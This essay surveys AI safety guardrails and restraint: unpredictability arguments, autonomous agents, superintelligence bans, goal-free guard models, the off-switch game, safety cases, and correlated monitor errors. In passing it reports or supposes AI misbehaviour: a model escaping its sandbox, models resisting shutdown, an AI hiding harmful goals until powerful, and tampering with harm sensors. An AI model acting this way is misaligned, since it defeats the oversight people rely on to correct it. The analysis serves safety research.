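In an essay on what they call the prediction problem, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that safety doesn't require predicting every output, only predicting whether the outcome will fall within some acceptable set, such as the outcomes in which humanity survives. But they suspect that even this is impossible for a highly intelligent system. If a fairly simple procedure could tell whether the system's deliberation would lead to harm, the system could run it on itself and learn the result of its deliberation before deliberating. They think no intelligent being can do that with certainty, because the result depends on actually weighing the reasons, and they conclude that no such procedure can exist.

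They admit they have no proof of the assumption about deliberation, and it seems doubtful in easy cases. Most people can be sure, before thinking about what to cook for dinner, that they will not decide to poison their guests. The argument also doesn't apply to limits outside the system. A drone's planner could know in advance, without paradox, that the clipper will keep the drone from stalling. At most, the argument shows that nobody can be certain what an intelligent system will choose, which is a reason to limit what it can do.

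Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), whose work Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss, use the theory of computation to argue that no single algorithm can decide for every program and every input whether the program is safe to run. Suppose an AI runs another program and starts hurting people if that program ever finishes. To tell whether the AI is safe, one would have to know whether the other program finishes, and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can determine this for all programs. The same reasoning shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it works as a calculator, but engineers still make reliable calculators because they only have to check the one they built. AI developers could do likewise if they built systems simple enough to check, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the burden is on developers to show that they can.

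Developers might instead try to predict a system's goals and trust it to choose harmless actions. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues that these predictions would have to become more exact as the system becomes more capable. Suppose a delivery company trains a planner to reduce delivery times but leaves drivers' health out of its measure of success. A weak planner saves time by finding shorter routes, which doesn't harm the drivers. A stronger one that has already found the best routes can save more time by cutting the drivers' rest. The goal hasn't changed, but the omission has become dangerous. The paper cites a mathematical result showing that, under plausible assumptions, the harm from pursuing an incomplete goal can grow without limit. This is a serious problem for guardrails too, because engineers who designed them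 by watching the weak planner would have had no reason to protect rest breaks.

### Finite tests and unlimited situations

The philosopher Arvan (2025) argues in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that no amount of testing can settle how a language model will behave. Developers can test only a finite number of cases, while users can put the model in a practically unlimited number of situations. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, for example, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts that are 1,000 fragments long. Whatever the test results, many different rules would fit them but lead to different behaviour in untested situations.

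Arvan compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with a rule to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at the start of 2026, and then to lie. Both rules give the same answers until that date, so no earlier test could tell them apart. The date has passed, but the argument works just as well with a later one.

In this form, the argument would apply to everything people learn from experience. All the evidence that aspirin relieves pain also fits the rule that it relieves pain until 2030 and then becomes a poison. Nobody worries about this, because nothing in chemistry would make aspirin change in 2030. Arvan's case is stronger because a strategic system might have a reason to change. If it had harmful goals, its best plan could be to hide them until it was powerful enough to act on them. Developers would then see good behaviour in tests whether its goals were good or bad. They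 also cannot test how a model behaves with real power over humanity, only with simulated power, and the model may recognise the simulation.

This shows that tests provide the weakest evidence about the situation where a mistake would matter most, not that any model has such goals.

Researchers could try to avoid the problem by looking inside the model. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) describes this as one of the main strategies for making models behave as people intend. Arvan objects that researchers would still be generalising from the cases they had examined. But people dismiss the strange rule about aspirin because they understand how aspirin works, and a similar understanding of a model could rule out some hidden exceptions. Researchers don't yet have that understanding. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues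 that the methods for finding beliefs or intentions inside a model are too fragile and need grounding in its behaviour. Researchers would therefore still have to rely on tests.

Arvan's argument is strongest against controls that a model has learned, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. It also applies to a monitor that is itself a language model. It doesn't apply to a limit that engineers can prove will hold for every input. For instance, Sha's wrapper prevents an untrusted sorting program from deleting items without anyone having to test the program on every possible list.

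Arvan does not call for a ban either. He concludes in Scientific American that people can get adequate behaviour from AI only in the way they get it from each other, through police, armies and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. These measures are closer to guardrails than to restraint. His argument supports restraint only if police and deterrence would come too late to stop a system powerful enough to resist them.

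### Agents that write their own code

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, propose to withhold one kind of agent. They rank systems by how much control people hand over:

| Kind of system | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything about how it runs |
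| Router | Which of the available paths the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and what to give it | What functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when, how and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

Developers of a multi-step agent control the code it can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code can create processes that its developers never considered and that their guardrails therefore don't cover. Actions that each look safe may also combine to cause harm. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit of full autonomy that would justify these risks, and prefer semi-autonomous agents that leave people some control.

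OpenAI's long-running model, which spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, is the kind of case they were worried about. It also shows how hard it is to separate full autonomy from semi-autonomy. They define full autonomy as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent in a sandbox writes and runs code within constraints, so whether it is fully autonomous depends on whether the sandbox holds. Their proposal therefore still needs guardrails to keep such an agent semi-autonomous. A company could avoid this by never letting the agent run code, but the agent would then be much less useful.

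They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The episode is a good argument for keeping people in control of nuclear weapons, but the comparison that exposed the error was itself a guardrail.

### Weapons with unforeseeable effects

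In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also recommended prohibiting those that target people and regulating the rest. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Some, such as defensive systems that fire at incoming missiles, have been in use for years.

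Even a defensive system like this is unpredictable in one way, because the person who turns it on doesn't know when it will fire or at which missile. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains why the law may still allow it. Commanders must judge whether each attack is lawful, and with an autonomous weapon they must judge every strike it might make, wherever and whenever it is active, before they activate it. They can do this only if strict limits on targets, place and time keep the possibilities few. This seems feasible for a weapon that attacks only missiles in an area without civilians. But if machine learning can change how a weapon works after activation, its users may have no idea what it will attack, and the ICRC considers using such a weapon tantamount to firing blind.

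The ICRC has a legal and a practical reason for not relying on added safeguards. Commanders cannot delegate their legal judgement to a machine, however good its safeguards are. Enemies will also try to hack or deceive the weapon, so safeguards that work in peacetime may fail in war. The ICRC still demands human supervision and a way to switch off the weapons it would allow. It uses restraint to limit the risks to those that guardrails can handle.

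It also cites earlier weapons as precedents. States first tried restrictions and precautions for anti-personnel landmines and later banned them completely, but they banned blinding lasers before they were widely used.

### Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement was launched in October 2025, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and had 71,390 signatures by late July 2026.

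Their reasons vary. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wants researchers to find out how to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people". This is close to Kletz's idea of a material that doesn't burn. Others think superintelligence is unnecessary because AI tools built for particular problems, such as those in medicine or energy, could provide the benefits while staying under control.

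Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI go further and call for an international halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that AI may end up with goals nobody intended, because developers grow it through training instead of designing it piece by piece, and that a superintelligence with such goals would have reason to resist correction and the ability to succeed. They distrust safeguards mainly because developers can test them only on AI too weak to defeat them. The first real test would come with an AI strong enough to do so, and if the safeguards failed, nobody would get a second try. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers cannot reach to repair after launch.

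Yudkowsky's argument supplies the step missing from Arvan's. It also relies less on unpredictability than one might expect, because he predicts that a superintelligence would win without claiming to know how, as with Deep Blue.

Much depends on whether there is a sharp break between AI that people can control and AI that they can't. If capabilities grow gradually, weaker systems may reveal many of the faults in time, as OpenAI's model did in internal use. But a strategic system might behave well until the break, and developers would then learn less from gradual growth than they thought. The safeguards' record so far can't settle this, because nobody has used them on a superintelligence. The book's title expresses much more confidence than this evidence supports, but for most people even a modest chance of killing everyone would be enough reason to wait.

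### Proof before release

Stuart Russell also signed the statement. Hardin quotes him as saying that it is not a ban "in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers think has a significant chance of causing human extinction. Russell himself proposes making developers prove, before releasing a system, that it will not cross certain red lines.

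This is probably the strongest version of the case for restraint, because it doesn't depend on Yampolskiy or Arvan being right. If people can learn to predict what matters about AI, developers will be able to supply the proof; otherwise, the system stays unreleased. Developers are also free to choose a design they can verify, so the impossibility of checking every program doesn't excuse them from providing proof. Russell distrusts added filters because they leave in place a system that nobody knows how to prove safe.

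The difficulty with the proposal is defining what would count as proof. To prove that a system will not cross a red line such as "do not break into other computers", engineers would have to define a break-in so exactly that a program could check for it. They would also have to account for everything the system might do through other people and machines. Nobody knows how to do this for a large language model with internet access, so requiring proof would amount to a ban on such systems for now, even if Russell doesn't intend one. A requirement for strong evidence would be easier to meet, but regulators would then have to decide how much evidence is enough.

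### Would this rule out most technology?

One objection to restraint is that nobody could fully predict the effects of aspirin, aircraft or the internet when people began to use them. A rule against using anything unpredictable would have prohibited all three, along with most of what makes modern life comfortable.

Few supporters of restraint favor such a rule. Kletz wrote in 1978, in a passage that CEP reprints, that he was not suggesting a ban on plants with large stocks of hazardous materials. Where such stocks were essential, he was sure that good design and operation could control them. He only wanted designers to make small stocks one of their aims, because they had usually accepted whatever amount the design required without thinking about it. Mitchell and colleagues would rule out only the most autonomous of their five kinds of system. The restrictions that the Red Cross wants for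 weapons also have civilian counterparts. The ICRC (2019) pointed out that standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars already set strict requirements for human supervision, predictability and operating limits.

These positions suggest that restraint should increase with the harm a system could do and with how much it can do before anyone can intervene. An agent that runs a power grid would need far more restraint than a chatbot that suggests recipes. Using aspirin would be acceptable by this standard, since doctors could start with a few patients and stop if something went wrong.

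Working out how much harm a system could do is harder, because that is also a prediction. A small drone's weight, speed and fuel limit the damage it can do, but the harm a general-purpose agent could do on the internet depends partly on abilities its developers may not discover until after training. A hospital that uses a language model only to summarise records, on a computer with no outside connection, can estimate the worst outcome fairly well, but a developer who releases the same model to everybody can't, because users will decide what to connect it to. Supporters of restraint therefore want somebody to decide about the model itself before its release. Their opponents can fairly reply that the hospital's access to the model would then depend on the model's most dangerous use.

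## Positions between the two

Some researchers combine guardrails with restraint. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues would limit the guardrail itself to an AI that predicts harm but has no goals of its own. Stuart Russell and others have studied how to make a system that lets people switch it off. Another approach allows a powerful system only if its developers first show that its guardrails are adequate.

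### A guard without goals

A language model that monitors another may share its faults, including any tendency to deceive people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a different kind of guard, which Bengio and his colleagues call Scientist AI. They argue that people could lose control of an AI system only if it had intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. Scientist AI would have the intelligence but no goals, and it could only answer questions with probabilities. It would also start afresh with each question, which would make a long plan hard to carry out.

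Ordinary language models learn to imitate what people write, and people sometimes lie, flatter or put their own survival first. Scientist AI would instead treat what people write as evidence. If a mayor writes that a bridge is safe, the training data would record only that the mayor wrote it. The system would have to estimate separately whether the bridge is safe, and could consider that the mayor wants to be re-elected.

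Developers would also never reward the system for what happens after it answers. If they rewarded it for accurate election forecasts, for example, it might learn to influence voters so that its forecasts came true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes training it on a fixed set of data, where influencing the world would earn it no reward.

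To guard another AI, the predictor estimates the probability of harm if the AI takes a proposed action, p, and the probability of harm if it does nothing, q. The guard blocks the action if

log[p/(1 − p)] − log[q/(1 − q)] > T

where T is a threshold that people set. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of harm, so the rule limits how many times an action may multiply those odds. With natural logarithms, a threshold of 0.69 blocks any action that more than doubles them. Suppose the chance of harm is 1% if the AI does nothing. An action that raises it to 5% scores 1.65, so the guard blocks it. An action that raises it to 1.5% scores 0.41 and goes ahead.

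Comparing an action with doing nothing is useful when there is no safe fallback. Suppose a patient with sepsis has a 40% chance of dying without treatment and a 20% chance with it. A guard that rejected every action with more than a 10% chance of harm would block the treatment. The rule above gives the treatment a score of −0.98 and allows it.

But the rule can be too lax when the chance of harm is already high. The same threshold would allow an action that raises the chance of harm from 50% to 60% but block one that raises it from 0.1% to 0.3%. Somebody still has to choose a threshold that suits the situation.

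### Taking the gloomiest plausible theory

The guard also needs good estimates of harm, and several theories may fit the same data but disagree about what is dangerous. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, suggest listening to the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. They start with a weight for each theory and update the weights as data arrives, using Bayes' rule. They then prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

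true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any plausible theory

A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all likelier theories. The proof requires α to be smaller than δ times the true theory's initial weight.

Suppose three theories have weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and under them the chance that an action causes harm is 1%, 5% and 50%. The weighted average is 7.1%, so a guard that used the average and allowed a risk of up to 10% would let the action through. If α is 0.05, all three theories count as plausible, so the guard uses the highest estimate, 50%, and blocks the action. If α is 0.2, the third theory is excluded, the highest remaining estimate is 5%, and the guard allows the action.

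However, the guarantee may require a very small α. Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. The machine exploded if a payout was too high, so the best-paying arms were also the most dangerous. There were 1,024 possible descriptions of how the arms paid, all equally likely at the start. Being 95% sure of the bound would require an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. But when α was close to zero, the guard rejected almost every action. When α was close to one, it rejected few, and the machine often exploded. At values in between, the guard did about as well as one that used the average.

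The same test shows that a guard can be too permissive even with perfect forecasts. One guard used the true probability of harm, but many explosions still occurred when it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of causing one. A game could last 25 turns, and with a 10% risk on every turn, the chance of at least one explosion would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

### Could the guard itself be dangerous?

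Training might accidentally produce a predictor that systematically hides harm. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues argues that this is very unlikely. To let a harmful plan through, the predictor would have to underestimate the danger of many separate steps, and random mistakes would rarely line up in this way. The paper proves that, under its assumptions,

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

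Here R is the largest share of predictors that would be dangerous before training, among those that fit the training objective equally well. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

These figures are only an illustration. The inequality is a theorem, but the claim that C and R are small rests on informal arguments. Training that never rewards consequences gives the predictor no reason to hide harm, which should keep C small, but this is hard to check in a large neural network. The result also covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not mistakes caused by missing data, people who misuse the predictor, or text that attackers write to trick it. Bengio and colleagues also don't yet have a finished method for turning ordinary text into the kind of data the design needs.

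A user could also undo the restraint. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that someone could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach a goal and have another program carry out the answers. The paper suggests that a second Scientist AI could screen the questions and answers, but that laws and treaties would still be needed.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a more basic objection, a mathematical argument that a guard weaker than the AI it protects against cannot reliably block every harmful prompt. Bengio and his colleagues accept that the guard must be at least as capable as the other AI. The objectors then ask why anyone would use the untrusted AI at all. The best answer seems to be that companies may build powerful agents whatever Bengio advises, and a trustworthy guard would then be better than none.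 This makes Scientist AI a second-best measure when it guards somebody else's agent. Bengio and his colleagues suspect that stronger guarantees would require limiting the agent's own design, perhaps by building it out of Scientist AI.

Early tests of guards that predict consequences give mixed results. The guards use ordinary language models, so these tests do not evaluate Scientist AI itself. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tried them with four models on office-style computer tasks and simulated household chores. When the guard could block actions, all four models' safety scores on the computer tasks rose by 3 to 10 points out of 100. On the household chores, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose for one model and fell for the other three. The guard also meant that the models had to process about six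 times as much text on the computer tasks and three times as much on the chores.

The forecasts may not have caused the gains. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the forecasts' content with irrelevant text, one model's safety score rose by another 3.5 points, although it completed much less of its work. Perhaps being stopped and told to try again made the model more cautious, regardless of the reason given. The forecasts also tended to miss more dangers several steps ahead, where a guard would most need foresight.

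### When the proof is right and the drone still falls

Bengio's work on harm estimates belongs to a wider programme called guaranteed safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. Bengio and colleagues describe the programme as having three parts: a world model that predicts what an action will lead to, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the action would produce one of them.

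The drone with the stall clipper is a simple example. Its world model includes the wing's stall angle of 15 degrees, its specification forbids stalling, and a small program acts as the verifier by keeping the angle below 12 degrees. An agent that manages a company's email would need a world model that includes people and a specification that covers fraud, embarrassment and much else.

One objection is that a proof can be correct while the world model or the specification is wrong. If ice forms on the drone's wing, the wing may stall at 10 degrees. The clipper will keep the angle below 12, as the engineers proved, but the drone could still stall and fall. The specification can also leave out a danger, such as flying into a house.

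One reply is to have the verifier use several world models and several readings of the specification. It could keep a model in which the wing has ice on it, and limit the angle to 8 degrees until the evidence rules that model out. It could similarly give a weight to each plausible meaning of an ambiguous safety rule.

This helps with known uncertainties but not with possibilities that nobody included. Bengio and colleagues' bound holds only if the true theory had some weight at the start. If every theory on the list assumes a dry wing, even the most pessimistic one will be too optimistic. The paper also describes a problem that more data won't solve. While the instruments that record harm are working, "avoid harm" and "avoid recorded harm" fit the data equally well, and a system that learned the second could comply by breaking the instruments. The guard can keep both readings and treat tampering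 itself as a harm, but only if somebody thought of tampering.

The verifier has limits too. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* shows that a finite list of forbidden programs will always miss some dangerous ones. A verifier can avoid this by rejecting whatever it cannot prove safe. This blocks some harmless actions as well, but in a narrow job that may not matter much. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues for fixed-rule guards for agents that work in one field, because a guard that relies on a language model can make violations less likely but cannot rule them out. A shop's refund agent, for instance, could have a rule that no refund may exceed the price paid.

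### A machine that lets people switch it off

An off switch is useful only if the system doesn't disable it. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its switch, even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't fetch the coffee once someone turns it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, examines when a robot would prefer to keep the switch working.

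In their game, the robot is meant to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide. Suppose it estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. A rational human who knows which it is would allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad.

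| The robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Let a rational human decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The robot does best by asking. It loses nothing when the human stops it, because the human does so only when the action would have been harmful.

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. Asking is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, or 6 − 10e. This is more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4. If the human made mistakes more often than that, the robot would do better to act without asking.

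The 40% limit equals the robot's own chance of being wrong, and this rule holds generally. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, and the human errs with probability e, acting is worth 20p − 10 and asking is worth 10p − 10e. Asking is better when e is less than 1 − p, which means the human's chance of error is lower than the robot's estimate of its own. A robot that is 99% sure will accept correction only from a human who is wrong less than 1% of the time. A robot that is completely sure gains nothing by asking a perfect human and loses by asking a fallible one.

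A system that is certain of its goals has a reason to resist correction, even if its certainty is misplaced. This is a serious problem for the usual way of building AI, in which designers give a system a goal and the system treats that goal as certain. Engineers might add an off switch, but they would be relying on the system not to find a way round it. Bengio and colleagues report that some models have already resisted shutdown in tests.

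Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, more realistically, that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This makes asking a human attractive for important decisions, but the assumption may not hold for people who supervise a system much cleverer than themselves. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the toddler can't tell when the driving is bad. People might be in the same position with a superintelligence, and the more important its plans were, the less they might understand them.

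*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original assumptions about beliefs and errors as typically unrealistic, and works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of either. The main lesson seems to hold under such changes. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model humans with limited reasoning ability and still find that an AI will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain what the human wants.

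Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot with no idea what people want can't tell which actions are worth proposing, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. In the game, the robot can learn about its goal only from the human at the switch. If it could learn in other ways, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and decide for itself.

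The game also shows only what a rational robot with the right kind of uncertainty would do, not how to train a language model to have that uncertainty. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI instead learns from rewards when to act alone and when to ask. This may be easier to build, but asking then becomes a learned habit, like refusing harmful requests. Arvan's argument about finite tests applies to this habit, because a model may ask for permission in every test and stop asking in a situation that nobody tried.

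### Permission to proceed

Russell would have developers prove that a system is safe before they release it, which nobody can yet do for a large language model. A less demanding form of the same idea asks for a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Six British industries already use safety cases. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapt the method to advanced AI and divide the work into six steps. For a company that wants its staff to use a new coding agent, the steps might look like this:

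1. Describe the whole system and its setting, including the agents, their monitor and the people who review alerts.
2. List the unacceptable outcomes, such as an agent copying itself to an outside computer.
3. Justify any assumptions about the setting, such as that outsiders cannot steal the model.
4. Divide the system into parts small enough to analyse, such as one agent with its monitor.
5. Show that no part is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome alone.
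6. Show that the parts are unlikely to cause one together, for example by each copying a small piece of the model.

Developers can support the later steps with four kinds of argument.

| Argument | Claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system couldn't cause a catastrophe even without guardrails | Testers may overlook a way of doing it |
| Control | The system couldn't cause one with these guardrails in place | The system may be more inventive than the testers |
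| Trustworthiness | The system could cause one but won't | It may behave differently in new situations, or be hiding its intentions |
| Deference | Trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe | Somebody must first show that the advisers are trustworthy |

An argument from inability resembles restraint because it relies on the system lacking a dangerous ability. It is the first to fail as models improve. Developers then need an argument from control, which depends on guardrails. To make one, they assume that the model is trying its best to cause a catastrophe, and have testers play its part by looking for ways past the guardrails. If models become too capable for guardrails to hold, developers must show that the model can be trusted, which Clymer and colleagues think will probably require fundamental research advances. A working Scientist AI might eventually serve as one of the advisers in the last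 row.

Clymer and colleagues rate 16 safety arguments on practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems. None gets full marks on all three. Monitoring and reliance on a model's written reasoning are among the best. OpenAI has since reported that its Astra model reveals less in its reasoning than its predecessor did, so an argument that works for one model may be weaker for the next. Auditors would therefore have to keep checking a safety case after deployment and withdraw approval if its evidence no longer held. Clymer and colleagues also recommend that regulators review both the safety case and a "risk case" arguing that the system is unsafe.

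A safety case matters most when nobody knows whether a system is safe, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under OpenAI's iterative deployment, as Miles Brundage complained, the burden tends to fall on whoever wants to stop a release. A safety case makes restraint conditional, since the developer may proceed once the guardrails are adequate. Supporters of guardrails can accept this because it allows them to use any system they can defend. Many supporters of restraint can accept it too, though those who think nobody could ever write an honest case for superintelligence would expect a very long wait.

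The condition can apply before a system is finished. Clymer and colleagues wrote mainly about deployment, including use inside a company, but say developers could adapt their method to decide whether to continue training. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before frontier training runs continue. This would address the danger that a model does harm through its tools during training, which a check before release comes too late to prevent. This requirement is also harder to satisfy, because the developer must make claims about abilities the model doesn't have yet.

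The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, contains a similar condition for the most powerful models. Companies that sign it agree to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its large-scale risks acceptable. They also agree to use safeguards that are robust enough under deliberate attack, such as attempts to talk a model out of its refusals or retrain it to remove them. The safeguards must suit how the company releases the model. A filter on the company's own servers may be adequate for a model that stays there, but it does nothing for a model that anyone can download.

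The code's standard of "robust enough" leaves a lot to judgement, and so would a safety case. Suppose a regulator will accept a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. A developer estimates the chance at 0.02% from thieves stealing and misusing the model, 0.05% from an agent getting past the monitor, and 0.01% from everything else. These add up to 0.08%, so the developer may proceed. If the monitor estimate is too low by a factor of three, the total is 0.18% and the developer should have waited. The regulator would have to spot that error in an estimate from the company hoping to deploy the system.

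## Whether a guardrail's reliability can be measured

A developer who estimates a 0.05% chance that an agent will get past its monitor needs evidence for that figure. Supporters and opponents of guardrails disagree about whether any available evidence is good enough. Engineers had much of this argument before language models existed, over the software in aircraft and nuclear power stations.

### Rare misses and many events

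Let q be the fraction of dangerous events that a guardrail misses, and N the number of dangerous events it meets. If the events are independent, the chance that it stops all of them is (1 − q)^N, so

chance of at least one miss = 1 − (1 − q)^N

Suppose a filter misses one dangerous request in 100,000 and receives a million dangerous requests. It will miss ten on average, and the chance that it misses at least one is 99.995%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the filter could miss only about one in 100 million.

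N counts only dangerous events. If a chatbot answers a billion requests a day and one in 100,000 is dangerous, it receives 10,000 dangerous requests a day and a million in 100 days. A program that summarises records for one hospital may not receive a million dangerous requests in its lifetime. The same filter could therefore be adequate for the hospital and certain to fail for the chatbot. Better guardrails lower q, while restraint, such as limiting who can use a system, lowers N.

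In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) apply the same formula to aircraft. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second runs 360,000 times in a ten-hour flight. Keeping the chance of a failure during the flight below one in a billion requires a chance of failure below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ on each input.

### Layers and shared causes

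Adding layers can easily reach such numbers if the layers fail independently. Three guardrails that each miss 1% of dangerous events would then all miss the same event only one time in a million. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times. If they all failed in the same conditions, they would fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them would add no protection.

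Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several layers at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide the cause into two parts. The root cause is what goes wrong, such as a calibration mistake. The coupling factor is what the layers share that exposes them all to the root cause, such as the same design, software, staff or location.

The most common way to estimate the effect is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta, written β, is the fraction of each layer's failures that come from a shared cause. For three layers that each miss a fraction q,

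joint miss rate ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]³

If q is 1% and β is 10%, the joint rate is 0.001 + 0.0000007, or about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times worse than for independent layers. A fourth layer with the same weakness would make almost no difference, because it would shrink only the second term, which is already tiny. Reducing β to 1% would lower the joint rate to about one in 10,000.

The model crudely assumes that a shared cause always defeats every layer. Choosing β is also partly guesswork. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, has a checklist of 37 questions that gives a β between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the devices that carry out a shutdown. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem arbitrary. The standard was written for hardware such as pressure sensors, so its range is a poor guide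 to AI filters.

Layers can fail together even when they have nothing in common. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose 90% of dangerous requests are easy and no filter misses them, while the other 10% are hard and every filter misses a tenth of those. Each filter then misses 1% overall. Even if three filters decide independently, they will all miss one hard request in a thousand. That is one dangerous request in 10,000, whereas multiplying their overall miss rates would give one in a million.

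Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on seven inputs in 10,000. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini conclude from this and similar experiments that using several diverse versions together is more reliable than using one, but by much less than if the versions failed independently.

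### A model guarded by its own copy

A second copy of a language model has the same training as the model it monitors, so any gap in that training that causes the model to misclassify a dangerous command as harmless is also present in the copy. Using a copy is still appealing because the developer already has it and it is exactly as capable as the model it monitors.

The copy may not make every mistake the original makes. Its instructions are to look for danger instead of finishing a task, and the developer can show it a proposed command without the web page that led the model to issue it. So β should be below 100%, but nobody can tell how far below without measuring it.

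In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, versus a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. This agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. The researchers also used some models to mark others' answers. A model tended to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company.

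Getting the monitor from another company may not help either. A Google model and one from the company Writer had no publicly stated connection, but they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. They estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

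n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Five small models, each asked in two different ways, served as ten judges. The correlation between their errors was 0.206, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 judges, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts.

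Suppose two monitors serve as guardrails and each misses 8% of dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, 0.64% of dangerous actions would get past both. If shared misses were 7.7 times as common, about 4.9% would get past both, and the second monitor would catch fewer than half of the actions the first missed.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. People will rely more on AI to check AI as mistakes become harder for them to spot, but the checkers will also be more likely to share those mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that errors are also correlated between language models and decision models, which are cheaper and faster, so using a different kind of AI judge may not solve the problem. Some of this correlation may come from disagreement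 among the human raters who supplied the correct answers, but the data are not enough to separate the possible causes.

None of these experiments tested guardrails that watch for dangerous actions, so their figures don't transfer directly. But given their results, anyone who multiplies the layers' miss rates needs to show that the layers fail independently.
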